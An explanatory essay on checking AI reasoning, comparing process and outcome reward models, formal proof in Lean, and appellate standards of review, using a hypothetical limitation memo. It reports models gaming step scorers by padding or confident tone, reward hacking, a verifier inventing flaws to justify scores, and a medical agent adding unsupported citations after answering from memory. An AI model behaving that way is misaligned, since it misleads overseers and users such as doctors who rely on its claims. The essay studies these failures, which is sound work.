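Developers also often give results priority over step scores. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, dropped step rewards from the training of its R1 model. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, use them only as a fallback. In the kind of training they study, a model writes a group of G solutions to a problem and learns from the differences in their rewards. If all of them are right or all are wrong, it learns nothing from the rewards. With a success rate of p, the chance of this is

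pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ

If a model has a 5% chance of solving a hard problem on each attempt, the chance that all eight solutions in a group are wrong is about 66%. VeriGate uses final answers when a group contains both right and wrong ones, and uses step scores only when every answer is wrong. Agrawal and colleagues report that it raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks by about 20% for a small model and 12% for a larger one.

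Outside mathematics, step scores have often lost their advantage. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, compared reward models in 14 subjects and ran further tests on medical and legal exam questions. Process reward models did better in mathematics, as Lightman and colleagues had found. In the other subjects, ordinary outcome reward models did as well as process reward models, and an outcome reward model that wrote out an assessment before giving a verdict performed best. Lee and colleagues blame errors in automatic step labels. They add that a checker has more chances to misjudge a long solution, and that a checker that stops at the first mistake penalizes a solution that later corrects itself.

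Lee and colleagues' comparison is weaker evidence against checking reasoning than it first appears. The outcome reward models also read every step, though they learned only from final answers. Lee and colleagues judged them by how often they picked a right answer, so picking a right answer with bad reasoning didn't lower a model's score.

### Medicine, law and finance

*MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of bad medical reasoning that would pass a check of the final answer. The reasoning contains an invented laboratory result, relies on it in later steps and still reaches the correct diagnosis, a tumour called an immature teratoma. Comparing the reasoning with the patient's record would expose the invented result. Other errors in the benchmark, such as omitting a necessary question about safety, leave nothing to look up.

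The benchmark has 6,500 questions, and 86 physicians reviewed its labels. A process reward model trained on similar cases caught 97.5% of steps with wrong numbers, but only 68.8% of missed safety checks and 53.4% of missing prerequisites. Reward models trained on mathematics missed most clinical errors. So step scoring can work in medicine, but it needs medical training data and is weakest at catching omissions, the kind of error in the limitation memo. The errors were also artificial, since language models had inserted them into correct reasoning.

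Better step checking improved the final answers only slightly. Using the medical reward model's scores to weight a vote among 64 candidate answers raised accuracy by 0.24 to 1.10 percentage points.

Legal researchers disagree about what to score. *LegalReasoner* (2025) rates each step for correctness, for how far it advances the argument and for its potential. *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction* (2026) rewards a model for identifying factors that affect a criminal sentence, such as the amount of money involved and the defendant's attitude toward confessing. It adds this reward to one for predicting the sentence, because a right prediction can come from wrong reasoning. In *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a sentence prediction starts with 100 points and loses one for each month of error, regardless of the reasoning.

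*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists one specialized model for finance, Fin-PRM, and a single model is weak evidence for the whole field.

The survey also reports that nobody has a principled way to decide where one step ends and the next begins, which is a particularly serious problem in law. The arithmetic in line 4 of the limitation memo is correct, but the line also relies on an unstated assumption about the cracks. If that assumption had its own line, a checker could assess it. As the memo is written, a checker might approve the dates and go on to the next line.

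*ContextPRM* (2025) scores how well steps fit together instead of whether each is correct, which avoids some of the differences between subjects. It improved answer selection in several subjects outside mathematics. But coherence is a poor test of the limitation memo, whose steps fit together smoothly from the inspection report to the deadline.

A checker may also blame the wrong step. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* that a mistake can look reasonable until a later step depends on it. They therefore test whether each step follows from what came before and can support what comes next. In a legal memo, a slightly loose paraphrase of a rule might do no harm until the memo applies it to the facts.

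### The cost of labels

Labeling every step takes much more work than marking a final answer. The solutions in two widely used mathematics benchmarks average 7.1 and 13.4 steps, according to the survey by Zheng and colleagues. Labelers also need to understand the subject, and in medicine even qualified ones sometimes disagree. Two sets of physicians' labels for the same steps in *MedPRMBench* matched 84.7% of the time.

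Lightman and colleagues have a good reply to the objection that checking each step takes more work than marking the final answer. Marking the answer takes less work only if somebody already knows the right one. Otherwise, a reviewer can establish that a solution is correct only by looking for its first mistake, which is the same work as labeling the steps. For much expert work, then, reviewers can't save effort by checking only the answer. Lightman and colleagues also found that they could get the same benefit from about 2.6 times fewer labels by concentrating on convincing wrong solutions.

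Software can further reduce the effort of checking, but experts still improve the results. When Zheng, Wang and colleagues trained their medical model without the physicians' corrections, it caught fewer wrong steps. It also raised false alarms in 5.6% of error-free solutions, compared with 2.1% when trained with the corrections.

### Learning to please the scorer

Ought's warning about measures that an AI can game also applies to step scores, because a process reward model is a substitute for what the developer wants. Agrawal and colleagues found that when they trained a model to maximize its combined step scores, the scores rose while the share of right answers stayed flat. The survey by Zheng and colleagues describes how this can happen. If training adds up the step scores, a model can raise its total by writing extra steps that are correct but pointless. It can also learn a format or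 a confident tone that the scorer rates highly. If the scorer and the model learned from similar data, they may make the same mistakes, which the scorer will then reward.

Scoring the reasoning by its lowest-scoring step removes the reward for padding. VeriGate reduces the problem by using final answers to override the scorer, but this works only where somebody knows the correct answers. On other tasks, developers have to keep testing the scorer against people or different models.

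The objection applies less to a person checking a finished memo. A model in training may go through millions of variations until one scores well, while a memo's author usually gets one attempt. But if an AI company trains its model on lawyers' ratings of memos, the model can learn to please lawyers in the same way. A reader can also check only the steps on the page, which may not be the ones that produced the answer.

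### Formal proof

Formal proof avoids both the labels and the learned scorer. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from stated axioms, definitions and earlier results. A small program checks the proof, so it doesn't matter how persuasive it is or whether a person or an AI wrote it.

If Lean accepts a proof, mathematicians don't have to follow the argument to know that it is valid. They still have to check that the theorem in Lean is the one they had in mind, that its definitions have their usual meaning, and that the proof relies on no extra assumptions. Zheng and colleagues recommend more generally that people check intent and leave checking correctness to software.

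Checking the statement still takes care. Lean's natural numbers, for example, have no negative values, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Someone might use them to define a claim's "days to spare" as the deadline minus the filing date, and define a claim as in time if it has at least zero days to spare. Lean will then accept a proof that every claim is in time, however late the owner filed it, because each step is valid and the error is in the definition.

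A formal version of the limitation memo would at least expose its gap. If the statute's rule were stated correctly, Lean would reject the step to line 4 until someone added the premise that the owner had no reason to know of the defect before the report. Lean could not establish whether that premise was true, so a lawyer would still have to decide that from the evidence.

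## The case for checking only the results

If someone knows the right answer or can test for it, a reviewer can check an AI's result without trusting the AI, just as Lean can check a proof no matter who wrote it. The reviewer doesn't have to follow or believe the AI's account of how it reached its answer, so the check works just as well if that account is incomplete, unreadable or made up afterwards.

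Most users care mainly about results. A patient wants the right diagnosis, and the homeowner wants to know whether she can still sue. Appellate courts take a similar view when they uphold a correct judgment that the lower court reached for the wrong reasons.

Checking only results also lets an AI find methods that its reviewers would not have approved, such as AlphaGo's Move 37. DeepSeek relied on this argument in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its report on training a model to reason. The company skipped the usual first stage, in which a model imitates human-written solutions, because it suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. Human-written solutions also tend to leave out the rechecking and second thoughts that help solve hard problems.

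### Training on checkable answers

DeepSeek used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as the usual method of training on human feedback, except that a function that checks answers takes the place of the learned reward model. For the first version of the model, R1-Zero, training worked as follows:

1. DeepSeek collected problems with known answers, and programming tasks with tests.
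2. The model wrote 16 solutions to each problem.
3. A program compared each final answer with the known one, or ran the tests. A right answer earned a reward and a wrong one earned nothing. The model also earned a reward for putting its reasoning and its answer in the required places.
4. The program compared each solution's reward rᵢ with those of the other solutions to the same problem:

   Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

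5. Training made solutions with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely, with limits on how far the model could change at once.

Suppose 4 of the 16 solutions are right, each right answer scores 1, and all 16 have the required format. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right solution about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The same number applies to every word of a solution, so training reinforces a bad step in a solution with the right answer as much as the good steps around it.

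R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition with numerical answers, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its solutions also grew longer, and it began to go back over its own steps without being shown how.

The method depends on a good check. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls matching final answers simple but brittle, since a model can solve a problem and still lose the reward by writing the answer in an unexpected form. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. When DeepSeek trained the full R1 model, it added a reward for keeping to one language. This slightly reduced performance, which suggests that the reasoning that worked best was not the easiest for a person to check.

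### Why DeepSeek set process reward models aside

*DeepSeek-R1* lists process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts and gives three reasons. Reasoning steps are hard to define, and labels for them are either unreliable or expensive. A model in training also learns to exploit a learned scorer, so developers have to keep retraining the scorer, which takes computing power and complicates the work.

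The last reason applies to learned scorers in general. DeepSeek also avoided learned outcome reward models for reasoning tasks and used fixed rules instead. It had no such rules for general requests, so it used learned reward models for those, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, because longer use led to reward hacking. DeepSeek found that process reward models were good at picking the best of several answers, and cautioned that its own failure with them did not show that they couldn't work in training.

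### How much data outcome labels need

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, training on outcome labels needs only modestly more data than training on step labels, even though outcome labels don't show where a mistake occurred.

In their setting, a policy is a rule for choosing the next step, and each of H steps earns a reward. The learner has records of n attempts by an old policy but sees only the total reward for each. From a set of |R| candidate reward functions, it picks the one whose totals best fit the records, and uses it to estimate the average total reward of a new policy. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error of that estimate is at most a constant times

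√(H³ · C · log(|R|/δ) ÷ n)

C measures how well the old attempts cover what the new policy does. For each action in each situation, the ratio is how often the new policy takes that action divided by how often the old policy did. C is the largest of these ratios.

Four times as many attempts halve the error. If C stays the same, a task with twice as many steps needs eight times as many attempts for the same guarantee, which is a large but manageable increase. Earlier analyses compared the policies on whole sequences of steps, which can make the number of attempts needed grow exponentially with the number of steps. Suppose the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take a certain action at each of ten steps, and earlier actions don't affect later situations. The ratio is 2 for any single step but 2¹⁰, or 1,024, for the whole sequence. Jia and colleagues proved that the single-step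 ratio is enough.

The proof assumes that the true reward function is among the candidates, that the attempts are independent, and that the old policy sometimes took each action the new one takes. It also assumes that the current situation contains everything that matters from the past, which is a problem for language models. If the situation is all the text so far, two solutions that differ in their first line can never reach the same situation afterward. In discussing a related training method, Jia and colleagues acknowledge that C then essentially becomes the ratio for the whole sequence.

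The theorem also concerns total reward. The learned function can overrate one step and underrate another by the same amount without changing the total. So the theorem supports training on results, but it doesn't show a reviewer how to find the faulty line in a memo.

Learning from outcomes alone can also take far more attempts when an AI has to gather its own data by trial and error. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) presents a two-step problem in which a learner that sees only outcomes needs a number of attempts that grows exponentially with d, the number of dimensions of the reward function. With feedback on each step, the number grows roughly with d².

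Developers who derive step labels from final answers usually label each step with the chance of success after it. Jia and colleagues prove that rewarding this label can lead to a worse policy, while rewarding the change in that chance does not. If a step lowers the chance of success from 90% to 75%, a label of 0.75 makes it look good, but the change of −0.15 shows that it did harm.

### Learning to check steps from final verdicts

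Training on results can even improve step checking. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) used a method called TIPS to train models to judge solutions. The model writes an assessment, labels each step right or wrong, and gives a verdict on the final answer. It receives a reward of 1 if the verdict is correct and 0 otherwise, regardless of the step labels.

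They tested the models on ProcessBench, a set of mathematical solutions in which a model must find the first wrong step or report that there is none. Training on only about 3,200 solutions raised a small model's score from 60.3 to 85.2 out of 100. GPT-5.4 scored 79.4 without special training. A process reward model trained on human step labels scored 56.5, but it was built on an older model, so the labels may not explain the whole gap.

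The gain depended on the written assessment. When Fan and colleagues had another small model give its labels without one, training raised its score by 0.7 points instead of 13.9. Their explanation is that checking the steps helps the model reach the right verdict, so rewarding the verdict strengthens the checking. They derive a lower limit on how much the assessment must reveal about the steps:

information about the steps ≥ initial uncertainty about the result − a term for errors in the verdict − uncertainty about the result once the steps are known

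In mathematics, the last term is small because anyone who knows which steps are right can usually tell whether the answer is right. It is large in the limitation memo, because someone can know that line 4 is unsupported and still not know whether the claim is in time. A model could learn to predict rulings on such claims without learning to notice the missing support.

The experiments fit this explanation. When AI agents use tools and search for information, they often fail because of something they didn't do, and on these tasks the same small model improved only from 43.7% to 49.1% at finding the first error. A weaker model's verdicts on mathematics kept improving while its step checking got worse, so a developer who tracked only the verdicts would have missed the decline.

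### Right answers and invalid proofs

Uesato and colleagues had already found models reaching right answers through wrong steps in school arithmetic. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reported the same problem in much stronger models. Models trained on final answers had nearly perfect scores in some mathematics competitions, yet they often wrote invalid proofs and often accepted other invalid proofs as correct.

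Many proof problems have no final answer to compare, because the question already states the result and the solver supplies only the argument. Much expert work is partly like this. A lawyer who files a brief needs the argument as well as the conclusion, since the judge will read it.

Shao and colleagues, who work at DeepSeek, therefore trained a verifier to read proofs. Mathematicians scored sample proofs 1 if they were complete and rigorous, 0.5 if they had minor errors or omissions, and 0 if they had a fatal flaw. The verifier listed the problems it found and predicted the score s. If its prediction was s′, it earned

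1 − |s′ − s|

This reward had the same weakness as other result checks. A verifier could earn full marks by correctly giving a bad proof a score of 0 and inventing a flaw to justify it. The researchers added a second model to check whether the reported flaws existed and justified the score. The average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but its scores did not become more accurate, so checking only the scores would have shown no improvement. Because the second model also measured the quality of the analyses, some of the gain may come from the verifier learning to write analyses that this model rates highly.

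The finished system's proofs provide better evidence, because human experts graded them. The system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the top human score was 90. DeepSeek had chosen not to use step scorers for R1, but less than a year later it got these results by rewarding sound reasoning.

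### Long chains of reasoning

Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, compares an AI's chain of reasoning to a factory line with one inspection at the end. Each stage blurs the difference between good and bad work at earlier stages, so the final result contains less and less information about a stage the further back it is. If a fraction η of the signal survives each stage, only ηᵏ is left after k stages. In simplified form, n final results are enough to judge a stage k stages from the end if

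n · Δ² · ηᵏ ≥ 1

where Δ² is the strength of the original signal. With 10,000 silicon wafers, Δ² = 0.2 and η = 0.85, this reaches back about 47 stages, so a 50-stage process needs at least one earlier inspection. Testing ten times as many wafers adds only 14 stages. With η = 0.90 the reach is 72 stages, and the final test is enough.

Emadi argues that language models have the same problem, since different early steps can lead to similar later text. Having the model finish a solution many times helps only a little, because the attempts resemble each other. If their results have a correlation of 0.1, any number of attempts gives no more information than ten independent ones.

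A separate calculation concerns how to combine step scores. If each of 100 steps has a 99% chance of being right, a chain has 99 right steps on average. But the chance that all 100 are right, assuming that errors are independent, is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

If each step in a 100-step chain of reasoning has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, about 63% of such chains contain a mistake. This is a reason not to grade a chain by adding up its step scores, since the average chain would still score 99 out of 100.

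Emadi reaches a different conclusion from Jia and colleagues because the two make different assumptions. In Emadi's setting, C grows exponentially with the length of the chain, so the bound that Jia and colleagues proved is no longer modest.

R1-Zero is harder to reconcile with Emadi's argument, because it learned to write very long solutions from final answers alone. This likely worked partly because R1-Zero could correct its own mistakes, while Emadi's account of a valid chain requires every step to be right, and partly because it had so much data. DeepSeek's programs marked about 5.3 million solutions over 10,400 rounds of training, with 32 problems per round and 16 solutions to each. Courts and hospitals produce results far more slowly.

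### Right answers with unsupported citations

In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) studied how result-only training affects an AI's citations. Their medical agent searches clinical guidelines, a database of medical facts and research abstracts, then gives an answer and a list of claims with citations. It first learned from examples with well-supported claims. Further training that rewarded only right answers raised its accuracy from 69.6% to 74.6%, but also raised the share of claims without a supporting citation from 16.5% to 31.8%.

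The agent had learned to answer from memory and add citations afterwards. When the researchers replaced the documents it retrieved with irrelevant ones, its accuracy fell by only about 5 percentage points.

They then trained another version that got credit for a right answer only if a cited passage supported every claim. They call this a faithfulness reward, but it tests whether claims are supported, so it amounts to an automated source check. Accuracy was almost the same, at 75.1%, while the share of unsupported claims fell to 4.7%. Irrelevant documents now lowered the agent's accuracy by about 17 points, which suggests that it was using what it retrieved.

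To check the language model's judgments, two physicians reviewed 300 of the claims, half from each version. The cited passages did not support 29.9% of the claims from the result-only version and 5.2% of those from the other version. The researchers had deliberately included extra claims that the language model considered fabricated, so these percentages are not estimates for all of the agent's claims, but they do confirm a large gap between the versions.

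A defender of result checks could reply that the agent's answers were just as good with or without the source check, but doctors use the agent's claims as well as its answers. Chen and colleagues give the example of an agent that recommends the right heart drug but reports a 38% reduction in cardiovascular events, when the reduction in the trial was 14%. A doctor who believes the larger figure may monitor the patient less closely or dismiss other treatments. In open-ended consultations scored by a language model, the version with the source check got 64.5 out of 100 for safety and the result-only version got 51.3.

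The source check in training had limits of its own. Nothing in the reward tested whether the answer followed from the supported claims.

### When no result arrives in time

All of these training methods need someone who knows the right answer or can judge the work. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that reliable rewards are hard to build for tasks such as writing, and leaves large-scale training on such tasks as an open problem.

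*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) gives the example of an AI compliance assistant that reasons in 12 legal steps. Labelling only the final regulatory verdict, rather than judging each step, may save less work than it seems to. A regulator may never examine the company, and a lawyer who gave the verdict instead would have to work through much the same steps.

Even when results arrive, a firm may get too few to learn much. Suppose one AI system is right in 80% of its limitation memos and another in 70%. By a standard statistical calculation, the firm would need court rulings on about 290 memos from each system to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

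People also tend to read too much into a single result. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked students to rate decisions such as a doctor's choice to go ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. The students rated the doctor's thinking more highly when the patient survived than when he died, although the doctor knew the same facts in both cases. Students who were asked said outcomes should not affect their ratings.

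A result is still some evidence about the quality of the work. Suppose a reviewer thinks a memo is equally likely to be good or bad, and that good memos are right 80% of the time and bad ones 50%. A favourable ruling should raise the reviewer's confidence that the memo is good from 50% to about 62%. A reviewer with outcome bias would raise it further and might stop looking for the memo's gap about the cracks. A firm can avoid this by having someone review the memo before the ruling, or by hiding the ruling from the reviewer.

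## The case for matching the review to the kind of question, as appellate courts do

A reviewer can check different parts of a memo in different ways, as American appellate courts do when they review a trial judge's decision. In federal cases, they decide questions of law without deference to the trial judge (de novo review). They accept a judge's finding of fact unless they are firmly convinced that it is mistaken (clear error review). They accept a judgment call, such as whether to give a party more time, unless it falls outside the range of reasonable choices or rests on an error (abuse of discretion review).

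Judges were using some of these phrases by about 1800. But Peters (2009) points out in *The Meaning, Measure, and Misuse of Standards of Review* that appellate courts did not routinely state which standard they were applying until the late 1980s and early 1990s.

If a trial judge had decided the four questions in the limitation memo, an appellate court would review them as follows:

| Question | Kind | Standard | The court rejects the answer if |
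|---|---|---|---|
| What does "the defect" mean in the statute? | Law | De novo | it reads the statute differently |
| When did the owner see the cracks? | Fact | Clear error | it is firmly convinced that the date is wrong |
| Ought she to have known of the defect once she saw them? | Mixed | De novo or clear error | this depends on the standard |
| Should she settle? | Judgment | Abuse of discretion | the choice was unreasonable or rested on an error |

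The last row is only an analogy, because courts don't review a client's own decision to settle. The closest equivalent is a judge's decision to approve a class-action settlement, which appellate courts review for abuse of discretion.

### Findings of fact

The Supreme Court's *Anderson v. City of Bessemer City, North Carolina* (1985) shows how much the clear error standard leaves to the trial judge. In 1975 a committee of four men and one woman chose a recreation director for the city. The men voted for a 24-year-old man with a recent degree in physical education. The woman voted for the only female applicant, a 39-year-old schoolteacher. After a two-day trial, a judge found that the teacher was better qualified and that the committee had rejected her because of her sex, and awarded her $30,397 in back pay. The court of appeals read the same record, concluded that the job was mainly about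 athletics, and reversed.

The Supreme Court restored the trial judge's finding. It held that a finding is clearly erroneous only if the evidence as a whole leaves the reviewing court with a "definite and firm conviction that a mistake has been committed". The justices thought both views of the job were plausible and that they would probably have upheld either one from a trial judge. When the evidence permits two views, the trial judge's choice between them can't be clear error.

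One disputed point depended on a witness's tone of voice. The woman on the committee testified that she had commented to the successful applicant on how his new bride would feel about the job. The trial judge thought the comment was a joke, while the court of appeals took it as proof that the committee had asked a man about his spouse too. Nobody could tell who was right from the transcript alone, but the trial judge had heard her testify.

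The Supreme Court also required deference when the evidence consists of documents, which appellate judges can read as well as trial judges can. It reasoned that trial judges become expert at finding facts, and that repeating their work would add little accuracy at a "huge cost in diversion of judicial resources". It added that parties who have already worked to persuade one judge should not have to persuade three more. Justice Blackmun did not join this part of the opinion because the case also involved witnesses, so the Court did not need to rule on the point.

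Lawyers still see a difference in practice. *Identifying and Understanding Standards of Review* (2019), a handout from the Writing Center at Georgetown's law school, advises that an appeal may have a better chance if the finding rests on a document rather than testimony, though it would still be difficult to win.

Suppose the inspector's note records that the homeowner saw the cracks in 2021, but she testifies that they appeared in 2023. If the trial judge believes the note, an appellate court will accept the 2021 date even if its own judges would have believed her.

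### Questions of law

The Supreme Court's *Salve Regina College v. Russell* (1991) concerned a nursing student who had signed a contract with her college to lose an average of two pounds a week. She did not lose the weight, left at the college's request, and sued. Rhode Island's courts let a party who had performed most of a contract enforce it, but they had applied this rule only to construction contracts. A federal trial judge predicted that the state's supreme court would extend the rule to the student's contract. He said he had been a state trial judge for 18½ years and had "a feel for" what that court would do. A jury awarded her $30,513.40, and the court of appeals deferred to the judge's prediction.

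The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that the court of appeals should have decided the legal question itself. Trial judges work alone and quickly, and spend much of their time on witnesses and evidence. Appellate judges can concentrate on the law, receive fuller written arguments, and discuss the case in panels.

A simple calculation shows what a panel can add. If each of three judges independently has a probability p of answering a legal question correctly, the chance that a majority is right is

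p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If three judges each have a 70% chance of being right and err independently, their majority has about a 78% chance of being right. The real gain is probably smaller, because judges who read the same briefs and precedents tend to make the same mistakes.

The majority also objected to relying on a trial judge's "inarticulable intuitions". If the judge's experience in Rhode Island had given him a good argument, he could write it down and the appellate judges could assess it. Chief Justice Rehnquist replied in dissent that predicting a court's decision takes experience of how its judges behave as well as legal reasoning, so an experienced local judge's prediction deserves some weight. In other expert work, the majority's approach works well if experts can put everything important into their written reasons. If they can't, a reviewer who reads only the reasons may reject a good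 answer.

### Judgment calls

The Supreme Court's *Pierce v. Underwood* (1988) involved a statute that makes the federal government pay its opponents' legal fees unless its position was "substantially justified". Tenants of subsidized housing had sued over the government's refusal to run a subsidy program. A trial judge found that the government's position was not substantially justified and awarded more than $1 million in fees.

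The Supreme Court reviewed this finding for abuse of discretion because the statute's wording pointed toward deference and the trial judge was in a better position to decide. The question was also new and depended on too many circumstances for a useful general rule, so the justices preferred to let trial judges gain experience with it first. They upheld the finding.

The Supreme Court did not uphold the amount of the fees. The statute capped them at $75 an hour unless a "special factor" justified more, and the trial judge had exceeded the cap for reasons such as the novelty and difficulty of the issues. The Court held that these reasons apply to a great deal of litigation and so are not special factors. The judge had therefore abused his discretion by misreading the statute, and appellate courts can correct an error of law even under the most deferential review.

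The Writing Center at Georgetown University Law Center lists other grounds for reversing a discretionary decision. The judge may have overlooked a relevant factor, relied on an irrelevant one, or failed to consider the available options. The appellate court then usually sends the question back to the lower court rather than answering it.

A reviewer could treat the memo's advice to refuse the builder's offer the same way. Reasonable lawyers could disagree about whether to take the 120,000, but the reviewer should send the advice back because it ignores a relevant factor, the chance that the claim is late.

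### Why courts divide the work this way

In *Miller v. Fenton* (1985), a case about whether a confession was voluntary, the Supreme Court explained that the standard of review often depends on which court is "better positioned" to decide the question. Trial judges see the witnesses, while appellate judges have more time to consider legal questions.

Another reason is that legal rules should be the same for everyone. If appellate courts deferred on questions of law, two trial judges in the same state could give "the defect" different meanings, and the result of a homeowner's claim would depend on which judge she got. A finding about when one owner saw her cracks has no such effect on other cases, so the public would gain little if the appellate court decided it again.

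An appellate court that reheard every factual dispute would also have less time for legal questions. Peters adds that clear standards discourage hopeless appeals because losing parties can judge how likely they are to win.

Deference can even make results more accurate. Suppose that trial judges get 80% of disputed facts right, and that appellate judges, who have only the written record, would get 75% right if they decided every dispute afresh. Suppose also that when appellate judges reverse only if they are firmly convinced of a mistake, they reverse 30% of the trial judges' wrong findings and 2% of the correct ones. In 1,000 cases, they correct 60 of the 200 errors and spoil 16 of the 800 correct findings, so accuracy rises to 84.4%. Reviewers who would do the task less well themselves can still improve the results if they step in only when an error is clear.

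Appellate judges work through the legal reasoning again and mostly accept the findings of fact it starts from, whereas a cite-checker verifies inputs such as quotations and case names and leaves the reasoning alone. One reason for the difference is that the legal system assigns appeals to senior judges for their expertise, which a cite-check barely needs. Another is that a trial has already tested the evidence.

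Appellate judges also check whether the record supports a finding, but they ask only whether the evidence makes it plausible. They are stricter about citations to the law, as they were in *Dec* and *Williams*.

### Mixed questions

A mixed question is whether the facts, as found, meet a legal standard. The Supreme Court's *U.S. Bank N.A. v. Village at Lakeridge, LLC* (2018) gives the current test for how closely appellate courts should review such a question.

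Lakeridge, a bankrupt company, owed more than $10 million to U.S. Bank and $2.76 million to its own parent company. The bank rejected Lakeridge's reorganization plan. The plan could still go ahead if another creditor agreed to it, but the agreement of an "insider", such as the parent company, would not count. A member of the parent company's board then sold the parent's claim for $5,000 to Robert Rabkin, a retired surgeon, who agreed to the plan. The bank argued that Rabkin was also an insider because he and the board member were in a romantic relationship.

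Under the test that the court of appeals used, Rabkin was not an insider if he had bought the claim at arm's length, as a stranger would have. The Supreme Court separated three questions that the bankruptcy judge had to answer:

- What is the legal test for an insider? Appellate courts decide this de novo.
- What happened between Rabkin and the board member, and why did he buy the claim? The judge found that they lived apart, kept their finances separate, and that he had bought the claim as a speculative investment. Appellate courts review such findings for clear error.
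- Given those facts, did the two deal with each other like strangers? This is the mixed question.

The Supreme Court unanimously held that the standard of review for a mixed question of law and fact depends on whether answering it involves mainly legal or mainly factual work. Appellate judges should usually decide the question afresh if answering it requires developing principles that other courts can use, and should usually defer to the lower court if it requires weighing evidence and judging credibility. The justices, quoting *Pierce*, described the factual work as dealing with "multifarious, fleeting, special, narrow facts that utterly resist generalization".

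Whether Rabkin had dealt at arm's length was mainly a factual question. Courts had used the idea of an arm's-length transaction for decades without needing to explain it further, so another appellate ruling would have given them little guidance. The appeals court therefore reviewed the bankruptcy judge's answer for clear error.

Even so, Justice Kennedy wrote that there was "some room for doubt" about the answer, partly because nobody had offered the claim to other buyers who might have paid more. Justice Sotomayor, writing for four justices, questioned the legal test itself. She thought the court of appeals might have done better to compare Rabkin with the insiders listed in the statute, such as relatives of a company's officers. That comparison might involve more legal work, and so call for stricter review. How closely a court reviews a mixed question can therefore depend on how it has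 defined the legal test.

The limitation memo's question about the cracks could be treated as factual or legal. Whether these particular cracks would have alerted an ordinary owner is mainly a factual question. But suppose the builder argues that every owner who sees a crack in a load-bearing wall must have it inspected. A ruling on that argument would apply to other owners too, so an appellate court would probably decide it de novo.

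The Supreme Court added that appellate courts must always correct a legal error that affects the answer to a mixed question. The gap in the memo could come from such an error. The AI system may have forgotten that the time limit can start before the owner actually knows of the defect, and that mistake would deserve no deference. Or it may have considered the cracks and decided that they were harmless, a judgment that deserves some deference. The memo has no argument on the point, so a reviewer can't tell which happened.

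The Supreme Court used this test again in *Bufkin v. Collins* (2025), which concerned the rule that the Department of Veterans Affairs must decide in a veteran's favour when the evidence for and against a claim is in approximate balance. The justices held that whether the evidence is in balance is a mainly factual question, so the court that hears veterans' appeals should review the department's answer for clear error.

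Sometimes a statute sets the standard of review instead. The Supreme Court's *Urias-Orellana v. Bondi* (2026) concerned a man from El Salvador who testified that a hitman had shot two of his half-brothers and vowed to kill his whole family. He had moved several times within the country, but men kept threatening him. An immigration judge believed him but decided that these facts did not amount to the persecution he had to prove to get asylum.

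Federal appeals courts had disagreed about how to review such decisions. Valdez (2026), in *Unanimous Supreme Court Deals Yet Another Blow to Noncitizens’ Access*, counts six that decided the question de novo and five that deferred. The Supreme Court unanimously required deference, even though nobody disputed the facts. An appeals court must accept the immigration authorities' answer unless any reasonable decision-maker "would be compelled to conclude to the contrary". The justices relied mainly on the Court's 1992 decision in a similar case and on a 1996 statute that adopted nearly the same standard. They added that deference made sense because asylum decisions depend so much on facts and credibility.

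The government agreed that courts should still decide de novo what "persecution" means. An asylum seeker can therefore get a fresh decision by arguing that the authorities used the wrong definition, but not by arguing that they misapplied the right one. This gives lawyers a reason to present factual complaints as legal ones, and The Writing Center at GULC advises appellants to do so whenever they can.

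Constitutional rights are an exception to the usual approach. In *Bose Corp. v. Consumers Union* (1984), a loudspeaker manufacturer sued the publisher of a product magazine over an unfavourable review. The publisher was liable only if it had known that its statement was false or had recklessly ignored whether it was true. The Supreme Court required appellate judges to decide for themselves whether the evidence proved this, even though it looks like a question of fact. It later explained in *Lakeridge* that appellate courts often do this in constitutional cases because they define a right's limits one case at a time.

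High stakes alone don't lead to fresh review, since the family in *Urias-Orellana* faced deportation and got deference.

### Right results with wrong reasons

Appellate courts sometimes review whether a decision was correct and sometimes how it was reached, depending partly on who made it. In the tax case *Helvering v. Gowran* (1937), the Supreme Court restated a settled rule that an appellate court must affirm a lower court's correct decision even if the lower court gave a wrong reason.

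In *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943), the Supreme Court treated a government agency differently. The managers of a utility company had bought some of its shares during its reorganization. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) refused to let them exchange those shares for shares in the new company on the same terms as other shareholders, saying it was following earlier court decisions about managers' duties. The Court found that those decisions did not support the refusal. The SEC also defended the refusal in court with other reasons, drawn from its experience with reorganizations. Those reasons might have been good, but the SEC had not given them when it made its decision, so the justices sent the case back.

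The *Chenery* opinion explains why the two rules differ. When a lower court reaches the right result for a wrong legal reason, the appellate court can supply the right one. Sending the case back would only waste time, because the lower court would make the same decision again. But Congress had given the SEC, not the courts, the power to decide what was fair in a reorganization. If judges upheld the order for their own reasons, they would be making the agency's choice. The same limit applies when a judgment depends on a fact that only a jury can find and no jury has found.

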